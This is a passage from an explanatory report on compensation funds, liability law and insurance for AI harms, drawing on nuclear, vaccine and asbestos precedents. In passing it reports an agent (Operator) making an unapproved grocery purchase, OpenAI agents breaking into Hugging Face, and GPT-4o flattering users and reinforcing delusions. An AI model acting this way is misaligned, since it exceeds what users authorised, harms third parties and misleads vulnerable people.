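A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so victims in countries that miss the deadline may have to wait before they can use the new rules against a company. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky, the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament.

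The directive also leaves out most purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries the agent causes but not for money the agent loses. JPMorgan, for example, leaves its customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) still allows people to claim under a contract or for someone's fault where national law permits it.

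A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault claims easier by giving claimants access to evidence and, in some cases, shifting the burden of proof to the company. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while a leading center-right member said the EU already had enough regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). One Green member wants the rules to cover testing and development too. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm that occurs before a product goes on sale.

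### Who would qualify under five proposals

*Sharing the Costs of Artificial Intelligence* (Yoshikawa 2020) proposes covering every accidental personal injury, which would avoid most questions about AI. The proposal is modeled on New Zealand's scheme, in place since 1974. Victims would lose the right to sue, and taxpayers would fund the payments. The woman with liver damage would not have to prove that the chatbot misled her, because she would qualify even if she had misread the label. Covering all accidental injuries also answers Ramakrishnan's question about why a fund should help only people injured by AI.

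If developers neither pay for injuries nor face lawsuits over them, safety depends almost entirely on regulators. Yoshikawa expects AI to become harder to regulate in advance as systems grow more complex, which is a serious problem for a proposal that relies on regulation. A scheme modeled on New Zealand's would also do little for victims of fraud or bias, since it would cover physical injuries and only some mental ones.

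A narrower European proposal from 2024 describes a fund that would pay for physical and mental injuries from "high-risk" AI systems, as the EU's AI Act defines them. Victims would still go to court over property and financial losses. Claimants to the fund would not have to prove a defect. One official would decide simple claims using a list of injuries, and a panel of three would decide complicated ones. The fund could then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

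The weakness is that eligibility depends on the system's legal classification, which depends largely on its purpose. A diagnostic tool that needs outside approval as a medical device would count as high-risk, but a general-purpose chatbot probably would not. Two people could therefore suffer the same injury from the same bad advice, and only one could claim compensation.

In *Who Foots the Bill?* (2025), Tran proposes starting with regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which the government relaxes some rules so that companies can test new products. If someone gets hurt even though the company followed the relaxed rules, the victim may struggle to show that the company broke any duty. Tran argues that the state helped create the risk and should therefore back a no-fault fund modeled on the vaccine program. Most sandboxes leave the company liable, and Utah's rules state that the government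 is not liable.

An injury table would suit a trial, because regulators could make companies register every participant and count every use. But Tran also supports the proposal by pointing to biased algorithms, disinformation and widespread job losses, and a fund that examines individual claims from a trial could do little about these. The need is not yet urgent either, since Tran concedes that existing liability rules have not yet produced pressing cases. The proposal is also national, whereas Tran expects in a later paper, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, that AI harms will cross borders more often.

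Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose a fund for people whose lawsuits would fail because nobody could have foreseen the harm, or because the case would be too expensive or complicated. They take the idea from schemes that repay savers when a bank collapses. They argue that foreseeability limits nearly every kind of legal liability, and some AI systems fail in ways even their developers could not predict.

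Erdélyi and Erdélyi would also change the test for negligence. American courts often treat a company as negligent if P × L > B, where P is the chance of harm, L is the size of the loss and B is the cost of preventing it. Erdélyi and Erdélyi would add the social value of AI innovation, U, so that the company is negligent only if P × L > B + U. Suppose each user faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 million injury, an expected loss of $100, and the company could prevent it for $60 per user. The company is negligent under the usual test, but not if a court sets U at $50 per user, because B + U is then $110.

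The victim would then lose in court, and the fund might refuse her too, because her injury was foreseeable and her suit failed for a different reason. The division of injuries between the courts and the fund would also change over time. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen the first injury of a certain kind, but after a few well-known lawsuits every developer could foresee similar ones. Fund officials would have to decide in each case what developers should have known at the time, which is one of the hard questions that no-fault compensation is supposed to avoid.

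Haykel's proposal covers AI agents and would define eligibility by listing types of harm, such as unauthorized transactions and disruption to a business. It could begin with a pilot for unauthorized payments above a minimum amount. In February 2025, for example, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs. He had logged it into his grocery account but had not approved the purchase. A fund could settle a claim like this using the log and the receipt, although $31.43 might fall below the minimum.

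Haykel acknowledges that nobody has good data on how often agents cause such losses. If administrators guess too low, the fund will run short, and if they guess too high, it will charge developers more than it needs. Some users might also buy something, regret it and blame the agent. A pilot would help provide the missing data, and its mistakes would mostly cause financial losses, which a fund can repay in full.

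## Who would pay into an AI fund, and what would they get in return?

Repaying people for groceries they never ordered would cost very little, but a fund that covered deaths and large accidents could need billions of dollars. The vaccine program gets its money from a tax on each dose, the nuclear system from insurance and an industry pool, and the September 11th fund from general taxation. The funding source affects who ultimately pays and whether a developer can cut its bill by being more careful.

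### A levy, an insurance pool or the public budget

Vaccines are taxed by the dose, but AI has no equivalent unit. Officials could charge developers per user, per unit of text their models process, or as a share of revenue. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at a rate of about $100 billion a year by July 2026. A 1% levy on that revenue would raise about $1 billion a year, more than seven times what the vaccine tax raises. The developers would pay the levy, but they would probably recover much of it by raising prices.

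A levy on revenue depends on sales, which can be a poor measure of how dangerous a product is. A company whose free chatbot thousands of distressed teenagers confide in might owe nothing, while one that sells an expensive coding tool would owe a great deal. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download might have no sales to tax and no way to count its users.

A flat rate also gives developers no reward for taking care. Congress originally set the vaccine tax by risk, at $4.56 for a dose of DTP and $0.29 for polio vaccine, before it switched to a flat $0.75 per disease in 1997. An AI fund could base its rates on past claims, for example by doubling the rate for a developer whose products had led to twice the average number of paid claims per user. This would work for common injuries, such as those from bad medical advice, because there would be enough claims to compare developers.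 It would not help with new kinds of disaster.

Compulsory insurance can deal with rare disasters somewhat better, because an insurer can inspect a company and set a premium before anything goes wrong. But in the nuclear pool, every reactor owes the same amount, regardless of how well it is run.

General taxation spreads the cost over everyone, including people who never use AI, and developers save no money by being careful. Its advantage is that a government can borrow several billion dollars at short notice.

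| | Levy on use | Insurance and a pool | General taxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Vaccine program | Price-Anderson | September 11th fund |
| Who probably bears the cost | Mostly customers | Owners and customers of every company in the pool | Taxpayers |
| When they pay | Before injuries | Insurance before, pool after | Usually after |
| Does a safer company pay less? | Only if the rate varies with risk | Yes for insurance, no for equal pool shares | No |

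### One liable company with compulsory insurance

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes special rules for a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law might define these events by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon), or what was damaged (such as critical infrastructure).

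Suppose an AI agent shuts down a regional power grid and causes $10 billion of losses. If this counted as a Critical AI Occurrence, the company that developed the model would be strictly liable. It would lose most defenses based on the victims' conduct, but it could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the damage or failed to limit their own losses. Victims could not sue the grid operator or anyone else, because the developer's liability would be exclusive.

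The law would also cap what the developer owed. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, though it might make them scale back their activities.

Trout would make developers buy insurance for these events, partly because developers may be unable to pay the damages a court awards, and partly because those who get furthest ahead may be the ones who most underestimate the dangers. A yearly premium is harder for a company to ignore than a disaster that may never happen.

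As *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes the insurance, only a few frontier developers would have to buy it, and only for catastrophes. But each policy would have a limit of at least $2 billion, and insurers could not exclude the harms they usually exclude, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary, which would have little reason to challenge its parent company.

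After talking to insurers, Trout estimates that this insurance would cost about 6% to 10% of the maximum payout a year for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars. At those rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, compared with $1 million to $10 million at typical rates for cyber insurance. Trout expects the ordinary market to fail for policies much above $500 million. The government should therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurance company that its customers own. If developers refused, the government could make the insurance industry set up a joint insurer, which would charge developers more.

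Insurers are pulling back from AI. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. Specialist AI policies pay at most $50 million, and Trout's plan would need forty times that for each developer. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

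After the power grid failure, the insurer would pay $2 billion and the victims would depend on the developer for the other $8 billion. If the developer could pay only $3 billion, the victims would get half of the $10 billion they were owed, because this plan has no industry pool to supplement the insurance.

### Making competitors cover the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the rest of the industry would have to cover the remainder. Friedman borrows the idea from state guaranty associations, which make other insurers contribute when one insurer goes bankrupt. In the same example, the other developers would pay the missing $5 billion.

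Victims must first show that a developer is liable under whatever law applies, so the plan is not by itself no-fault compensation. Friedman accepts that it would achieve little if courts rarely held developers liable. Weil and Arnold (2025) similarly argue in *Liability and Insurance Comments* that without liability, insurance probably won't make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause.

Each developer's share would depend on how much risk it posed. Friedman suggests a formula that includes the computing power a developer uses, the size of its models, and its revenue from AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which repays savers when a bank fails, uses broadly similar formulas to charge banks.

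Imagine that officials give five developers risk scores of 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8, and that the developer with the lowest score causes a disaster that leaves $15 billion unpaid. The other four would owe about $6.5 billion, $4.1 billion, $2.4 billion and $2 billion. If the second developer had cut its score from 25 to 15, it would have owed $2.7 billion instead of $4.1 billion.

But all three of Friedman's suggested measures depend on a developer's size. A company that doubled its spending on safety tests would owe the same as before, and could owe less only by building smaller models or selling less. The early nuclear system had a similar flaw. As Trout (2024) explains in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, the government charged for its promise to cover large losses at a fixed rate per unit of a plant's maximum power, so an operator could not lower the fee by running the plant more safely.

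Trout instead suggests that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on a regular survey of experts about the chances of various disasters. If the experts thought a run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the fee might be $100 million. A developer that persuaded them it had halved the risk would save $50 million.

The survey would pay people more for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. In theory, people would earn the most by answering honestly, provided most others did too. Officials could ignore a developer's own answer when setting its fee. Setting fees this way rewards care better than Friedman's measures do, but the fee would only be as accurate as the experts' guesses, and Trout accepts that the survey method needs more testing.

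### Government-backed insurance

In *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, Henson (2025) worries that insurers cannot price AI risks in the usual way because the harms are varied and unpredictable. Henson compares AI to nuclear power in its early days, when it looked profitable but nobody knew how much damage it might do, and proposes government-backed insurance similar to Price-Anderson, with its own pricing model and official oversight.

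Henson's examples include self-driving cars and tools that help hospitals manage risk. The proposal could therefore help individual passengers and patients. Trout and Friedman are concerned with catastrophes, so they mostly leave these people out.

But the comparison with nuclear power is weaker for these products. Serious reactor accidents are rare, so insurers learn slowly what they cost. Hospitals and car companies injure people regularly, so insurers could collect useful figures within a few years. CSIS reports that two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think fears about insuring AI are exaggerated, partly because existing policies already pay some claims. If they are right, the government could withdraw as private insurers took over, as it did for large reactors.

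Until then, taxpayers would bear any losses that the premiums did not cover. The government could ask for something in return. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for an AI insurance market, suggests security requirements, disclosure rules, or contributions from premiums to help manage disruption caused by AI.

| | Trout | Friedman | Henson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Catastrophes and near misses | Catastrophes | Wider range, including medical and transport injuries |
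| Main source of money | Developer and its insurer | Developer, then its competitors | Government-backed insurance |
| Must victims prove fault? | No | Depends on the underlying law | Depends on the final design |
| How care could lower the cost | Lower premiums | Smaller share, if the formula measures care | Lower premiums, if prices track risk |

### What five developers would owe

Ninety-five reactors share the cost of a large nuclear accident. If damage exceeded the site's insurance by $15 billion, each reactor would owe about $158 million. Five AI developers splitting the same bill equally would owe $3 billion each. Under Friedman's plan, the responsible developer would already have run out of money, so the other four would owe $3.75 billion each if their risk scores were equal.

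The contrast is a little smaller than it looks because some companies own several reactors. A company with ten would owe about $1.6 billion. But an AI pool would still have far fewer members, and losing one would greatly increase what the rest owe.

Current insurance would fall far short of covering these payments. CSIS reports that OpenAI has only about $300 million of coverage, a tenth of an equal share. Anthropic has agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement, half of an equal share, from its own funds.

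The largest developers could still afford it. In mid-2025, Trout found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout thought a sudden $20 billion bill might bankrupt Anthropic, which investors then valued at about $60 billion. That worry is now out of date. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November 2026 and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading. A payment of $3.75 billion would be less than 5% of that share sale.

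Share prices could fall sharply after an AI disaster, just when developers had to pay. Smaller developers would have trouble paying even in good times. In mid-2025 Cohere had revenue of about $100 million a year, and Mistral about $30 million. An equal share would bankrupt companies of that size, so the pool would have to charge them less or leave them out. If it left them out, someone would still have to pay for the disasters they caused.

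### Would a shared fund make developers careless?

The obvious objection to any pool is moral hazard. A precaution that costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $15 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points would be worth buying, because it would prevent $15 million of expected damage. But whether a self-interested developer would buy it depends on how much of the damage the developer would have to pay for.

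| The developer's situation | What the precaution saves it | Would it pay $10 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Owes everything and can pay | $15 million | Yes |
| Shares the whole bill equally with four others | $3 million | No |
| Is worth $5 billion, with no pool | $5 million | No |
| Is worth $5 billion, under Friedman's plan | $5 million | No, unless competitors press it |

Friedman's main answer to moral hazard is to make the responsible developer pay everything it can before its competitors pay anything. A rich developer would then have as much reason to be careful as it would without a pool. A developer worth $5 billion would still be too careless, but no more so than it is today. The pool would shift the other $10 billion of damage from the victims, who can do little about how a developer trains its models, to four competitors, who might be able to do more.

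Those four would together save $10 million in expected costs if the developer took the precaution. They could threaten to stop working with the developer, or offer to pay part of the precaution's cost. But each would save only $2.5 million, so each might prefer to wait for the others to act.

Friedman also worries about making a developer go bankrupt before its competitors pay, because the failed company might have been close to an important safety discovery, or less scrupulous competitors or foreign rivals might pick up its staff and technology. The law could instead make competitors pay once damages passed a fixed amount. That would bring back some moral hazard, since the responsible company would survive with some of its money. Friedman would reduce this by treating the competitors' payments as loans that the responsible company must repay, and by limiting that company's access to government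 grants. Risk-based shares would help too, but only if they depended on how careful each company was as well as on its size.

### Did reactor owners watch each other?

Much of the case for a pool is that competitors would monitor each other, and supporters often cite the nuclear industry as proof that this works. After Three Mile Island, reactor owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and shares good practices. In an online essay, aashishreddy argues that owners created INPO partly because they realized they might have to pay for each other's negligence through retrospective premiums.

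The timing does not fit this explanation very well. The retrospective premiums date from 1975, but the owners created INPO only after the 1979 accident. They could owe at most $5 million per reactor until 1988, by which time INPO was well established.

Trout gives a more convincing explanation. After the accident, owners saw that one badly run plant could turn the public and regulators against them all. Trout and other researchers also think INPO has worked partly because the government might impose stricter rules if INPO failed, and because the NRC can take away an operator's license. When one company ignored warnings, INPO shared them with the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

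Insurance did play a part through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual formed by owners that accepts only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections when it sets premiums. But *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, an online guide to insurance rules, explains that this company insures damage to the owners' own sites. Its premiums reward owners for protecting their own property and are separate from the pool that pays the public.

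The utilities' experience shows that a small industry can monitor itself quite well when its members share a reputation and fear a strong regulator, but it gives little evidence that shared premiums alone would have the same effect. AI developers would have far more money at stake, $3 billion compared with $5 million, even after adjusting for inflation. But they compete directly and keep many of their methods secret, whereas most electric utilities in 1979 served separate regions and could share safety lessons without losing customers.

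A pool could ask outside auditors to grade developers, so that developers wouldn't have to show each other their models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Friedman also proposes exempting safety agreements from antitrust law, which generally stops competitors from coordinating. Congress would have to write that exemption narrowly, because a group of large developers could use "safety standards" to keep smaller rivals out.

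A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and the case began to reveal damaging information about both companies. Other reactor owners pressed them to settle, and they did. Developers in an AI pool would have the same reason to keep a competitor's failures quiet, and they would also be protecting their own money.

### Paying for protection from lawsuits

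In return for paying into a fund, developers will probably want protection from lawsuits above all. Trout proposes capping their liability and fully protecting everyone else in the supply chain from claims over the same event.

One argument for the cap is that insurers can only cover a risk if they know the most they could lose. Another is that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so victims could be better off with a cap above that level and insurance to back it. Trout adds that AI may bring large benefits to people other than its developers, which is a reason to keep premiums affordable. Exclusive liability saves money, as liability channeling does in the nuclear system.

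The second argument has weakened since Trout made it in 2024. A $200 billion cap then looked like more than many developers could pay. A company worth $1.75 trillion might be able to pay more, in which case the cap would protect its shareholders at the victims' expense. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) see a similar problem with the nuclear cap.

Exclusive liability also gives companies that use AI less reason to be careful. A grid operator that connected an untested agent to its controls would owe its customers nothing if the agent caused a blackout. Trout replies that users have less influence over accidents as AI systems become more independent. That may be true of the agent's behavior, but the grid operator still decides whether to connect it.

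Some current proposals offer developers liability protection without asking them to pay into anything. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would let developers volunteer for certification by private bodies that the government oversees. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims when customers misuse their models. The SAFETY Act of 2002 set a precedent by limiting the liability of companies that sell approved anti-terrorism technology. But it normally requires the seller to carry insurance, so victims have at least one source of payment.

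A bill in Ohio takes a similar approach. If a licensed private organization had checked a product for a certain risk, courts would presume that the company was not liable for that kind of harm. As of August 2026, the bill was still in committee. Connecticut has passed a milder version. In a pilot starting in July 2027, a successful check will count as evidence in the company's favor.

Under the Ohio bill, the woman who damaged her liver could lose her claim if inspectors had checked the chatbot for dangerous medical advice. To win, she would need clear and convincing evidence that the developer had committed intentional misconduct, misled the inspectors, or hidden a serious risk it discovered later. Certification might make such injuries rarer, but it would not compensate her for her injury.

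The vaccine program also barred most claims over a vaccine's design, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Bruesewitz*, but it gave injured people a fund to claim from first. That is a much fairer exchange. A legislature that wants to protect AI developers could require the same order and still allow lawsuits against a developer that hid a known danger.

### Strict liability without a cap

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, opposes giving developers such protection. In July 2026 it published a model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, with no cap, and would treat developing and releasing their models as abnormally dangerous.

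A harm would count as catastrophic if it killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, did more than $1 billion of property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The bill would cover only developers that had used more than 10²⁶ calculations in a training run. If several of these developers had contributed to a model, victims could collect the full amount from any one of them, and that developer could then seek contributions from the others. A developer that published a model for download would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving it.

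In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. It also objects that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies, which have little ability to test or fix the model. The bill would void contract terms that make other companies cover a developer's liability under the bill. Hospitals and other businesses that use AI would not be liable under the bill, but victims could still sue them under existing law, so these businesses would still face some of the legal pressure that Trout's exclusive liability would remove.

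The bill could cover much more than sudden disasters because it adds up deaths and injuries over twelve months. If one developer's chatbots caused serious liver damage in 500 people in a year, the woman with back pain could use the bill. But a chatbot that answered health questions for 100 million people would also reach that threshold if it seriously injured one in every 200,000, and it might have helped far more people than it injured. Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability, that developers might withhold useful medical tools, would apply here even though the bill is meant for catastrophes.

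The bill also doesn't require insurance or create a pool. If a developer with $5 billion caused $15 billion of damage and no other developer had worked on the model, victims would recover a third of their losses. Friedman's plan would supply the other $10 billion, but it needs a strong liability rule like the bill's to work. A state could adopt both. Developers would get no liability cap in return, but the largest can now afford sizable claims, so they have a weaker case for one than the nuclear industry had in 1957.

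### What Congress is considering

Members of Congress have proposed several liability rules in the past few months, but none had become law by early December 2026. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, possibly including any state version of the Future of Life Institute's bill. In October, a House Democrat released a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Law360).

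Three newer proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

The third, the SAFE AI Act, deals most directly with compensation. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, announced its outline on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and the bill is now a discussion draft. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That could help a company like Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into, but it might not help the woman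 with liver damage, because she was using the chatbot herself.

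## What happens when many people are harmed at once?

When OpenAI's agents broke into one company, a fund could probably have paid for the damage easily. If they had broken into 10,000 companies in the same week, the fund would have received 10,000 claims before it had the money to pay them. Insurance works because most members have no loss in a given year, so their payments can cover the few who do. It protects much less well against correlated losses, which tend to happen together because they share a cause.

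### How much protection a pool gives

Suppose an insurer covers a million small businesses that use AI agents. Each business has a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year, so the insurer expects to pay $1 billion. If the losses are independent, so that one business's loss doesn't make another's more likely, the total will almost always fall within 3% of $1 billion. The insurer can charge each business $1,100 and be nearly certain of covering every claim.

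Variance measures how far a result is likely to stray from what people expect. The variance of the average loss per policy is:

σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n]

Here n is the number of policies, σ² is the variance of the loss on a single policy, and ρ is the correlation between the losses on any two policies. The correlation is 0 if the losses are independent and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The formula assumes it is the same for every pair of policies.

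If ρ is 0, the variance is σ²/n, and the insurer can make it as small as it likes by selling more policies. If ρ is above 0, the variance never falls below ρσ², however many policies the insurer sells. With a correlation of 0.01, the variance for a million policies is 0.010001σ², almost the same as the 0.01σ² for 100 independent policies.

| Policies sold, with a correlation of 0.01 | Independent policies that would give the same protection |
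|---|---|
| 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 99 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 can allow for a disastrous year. Suppose that 0.9% of the businesses have a loss in an ordinary year, and that once a century, on average, a shared flaw raises this to 10.9%. Each business's average chance of a loss is still 1%, and the correlation is 0.01. In an ordinary year the insurer collects $1.1 billion, pays $900 million and keeps $200 million. In the bad year it owes $10.9 billion, which is $9.8 billion more than it collects. Covering that shortfall would take the surplus from 49 ordinary years, and the bad year could be the insurer's first.

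### What would make AI losses happen together

Many AI products run on the same few models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use. If an update made one of these models give wrong advice about painkillers, the woman with liver damage might be one of thousands. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2025, when OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable. It reversed the change a week later because the model was flattering people and sometimes reinforcing their delusions.

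An insurer that covers houses in Florida can reduce its hurricane risk by also covering houses in Ohio, but a faulty AI model would reach customers in both states. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, point out that a model failure also lacks the features that help insurers deal with hurricanes. It may have no outside trigger, such as a named storm, and its severity has no accepted scale.

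Attackers could also use one weakness against many targets. Security researchers found a flaw that could have exposed customer data through every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce product. Other researchers have shown that a malicious instruction hidden in a message can copy itself from one agent to the next. Researchers found most of the known weaknesses before criminals used them widely, and none of the self-spreading attacks has yet caused a major loss.

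Copies of an agent may also make the same mistake without any attacker. If 10,000 employees receive the same misleading invoice, some will pay it and others will get suspicious, but 10,000 copies of one agent might all pay it. Agents can also react to each other, as trading programs have done in sudden stock market crashes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that no more than fifty people in the world study such failures full-time.

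Court rulings can also create correlated losses. A ruling that chatbots are products, for example, could make hundreds of companies liable at once for things they had already done. Unexpected changes in the law helped bring parts of the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

Nobody knows how large the correlation ρ is for AI. Developers run several models with different weaknesses, many businesses keep a second developer's model as a backup, and companies often fix flaws within days, all of which could lower it. Leung and colleagues say a serious failure at a major developer would prove them wrong if it caused losses at many companies but little disruption in the insurance market. Until a failure shows whether they are right, insurers have to guess, and an insurer that assumes a correlation of 0 when it is really 0.01 will hold far too little money.

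### When the payers are in trouble too

The formula describes only the losses and assumes that the insurer, or whoever else owes the money, is as rich after the disaster as before. That assumption may be badly wrong for AI, because a disaster big enough to exhaust a fund would probably also hurt the companies paying into it.

Suppose five developers could raise $200 billion in an ordinary month by selling new shares. If a disaster cut their share prices by 70%, the same number of shares would raise $60 billion. Their revenue could also fall, because customers would stop using the faulty model and regulators might make its developer withdraw it. A levy on revenue would then bring in less just as claims were arriving. Making the other developers pay the responsible company's unpaid damages would help less than it seems to, since investors might sell those developers' shares too.

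Insurers would suffer losses even if they had never covered AI, because they invest much of their money in shares and bonds. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the leading AI companies account for about three-quarters of the American stock market's returns since ChatGPT appeared. Insurers also use AI in their own work. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns that an error in one model could affect several insurers' calculations at once, even if they use different vendors with the same underlying model. If that model went offline, several insurers could be unable to process claims.

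Insurers can spread the damage further if they withdraw cover after a disaster. In 2026 dollars, the September 11th attacks cost about $14 billion in lost lives and $42 billion in property, but around $150 billion once lost economic output is included. Afterwards, insurers stopped covering terrorism or charged much more for it. Builders and airlines that needed this cover to satisfy their lenders had to stop work or ground planes until the government stepped in. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in the same way. This is only a scenario based on studies of large cyberattacks, but it suggests that a fund covering only direct damage would leave out most of the cost.

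### How much money could a fund have ready?

If an AI disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. A fund could charge developers that amount, which would be a fair price for the risk and about what a 1% levy on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would have raised at mid-2026 rates. But if the disaster happened after ten years, the fund would hold only $10 billion, or 1% of what it owed.

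Interest would not help much. If the fund earned 4% a year after inflation, it would need about 95 years to reach $1 trillion. If the disaster came after ten years, the fund would have about 1% of that amount, and victims would depend on somebody being willing to lend it the rest.

The nuclear industry's insurance and pool can together raise $15.5 billion before the surcharge, more than most industries have promised. But a catastrophe could cost far more. Friedman's examples are Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $125 billion, and the COVID-19 pandemic, which one estimate puts at $16 trillion for the United States alone.

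| Loss | Cost | Share that $15.5 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina | $125 billion | 12% |
| The AI disaster in the example | $1 trillion | 1.6% |
| COVID-19 in the United States | $16 trillion | 0.1% |

The COVID-19 figure includes much more than injuries and property damage, and no fund would try to cover all of it. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the direct, health-related losses alone at more than $10 trillion.

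### Three reactors at Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Their failures were correlated because the reactors stood next to each other and one wave flooded the equipment needed to cool them.

Japanese law made the plant's owner, TEPCO, liable without proof of fault and without a cap. This gave victims a stronger legal claim than Price-Anderson would have, but TEPCO could not pay what it owed. By April 2025 it had paid about 11.55 trillion yen (about $77 billion at 150 yen to the dollar) on more than 3.6 million claims, according to TEPCO's *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025). Japan IR's *Tokyo Electric Power Company Holdings, Incorporated* (2026), a summary of the company's latest business plan, puts the expected total at 13.67 trillion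 yen.

Nearly all of the money came as grants through a state-backed corporation that the government set up after the accident. These grants totaled about 11.49 trillion yen, according to an April 2026 notice from TEPCO. TEPCO's pre-accident indemnity contract with the government supplied only 188.9 billion yen, less than 2% as much. TEPCO was still receiving grants in July, when it got another 5.8 billion yen, according to its *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026).

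The state hopes to get its money back, partly by selling the TEPCO shares it took when it rescued the company. In November 2026 Japan's Board of Audit estimated that this would take until fiscal year 2050 if everything went to plan. If TEPCO's share price stayed where it was, recovery would take 15 years longer, according to the Japanese news story *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A government that rescued an AI developer would face the same difficulty, because repayment would depend on the value of shares in the company that had caused the disaster.

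The American pool would work better in such an accident, though still not well enough. The Congressional Research Service calculates that if three reactors at one site failed together, the liability limit would be $47.8 billion, because owners would owe three retrospective premiums for each reactor in the pool instead of one. They would owe about $498 million per reactor, so the extra money would come from tripling the burden on the same owners.

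### The Manville trust

Fukushima's victims knew about the accident, but Johns-Manville, once the largest American maker of asbestos products, injured people for decades before most of them fell ill. They had worked in different shipyards, factories and building sites, and had little in common except that they had inhaled asbestos. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and in 1988 a trust took over its asbestos claims, aiming to pay them in full.

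The trust's planners expected at most about 100,000 claims over several decades, but the trust received more than that within a few years. A judge halted most payments in 1990. When the trust resumed regular payments in 1995, it paid 10% of each claim's standard value, and in 2001 it cut this to 5%. In recent years the rate has been 5.1%. A claim for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, has a standard value of $350,000, so the claimant receives $17,850.

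People who claimed early did much better than people who became ill later. Price-Anderson limits early payments to prevent this kind of disparity. The trust received much of its funding in Johns-Manville shares, so the money available to victims depended on the success of the company that had injured them.

AI may be less likely to cause this kind of slow disaster because developers replace their models every few months, which gives a flaw less time to injure people. But a popular chatbot can reach hundreds of millions of people in those months, while asbestos took decades to reach its victims. If the harm took years to show, as a gradual effect on children's mental health might, the fund's administrators would learn how many people it owed only after they had paid the first claims in full.

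### How insurers are protecting themselves

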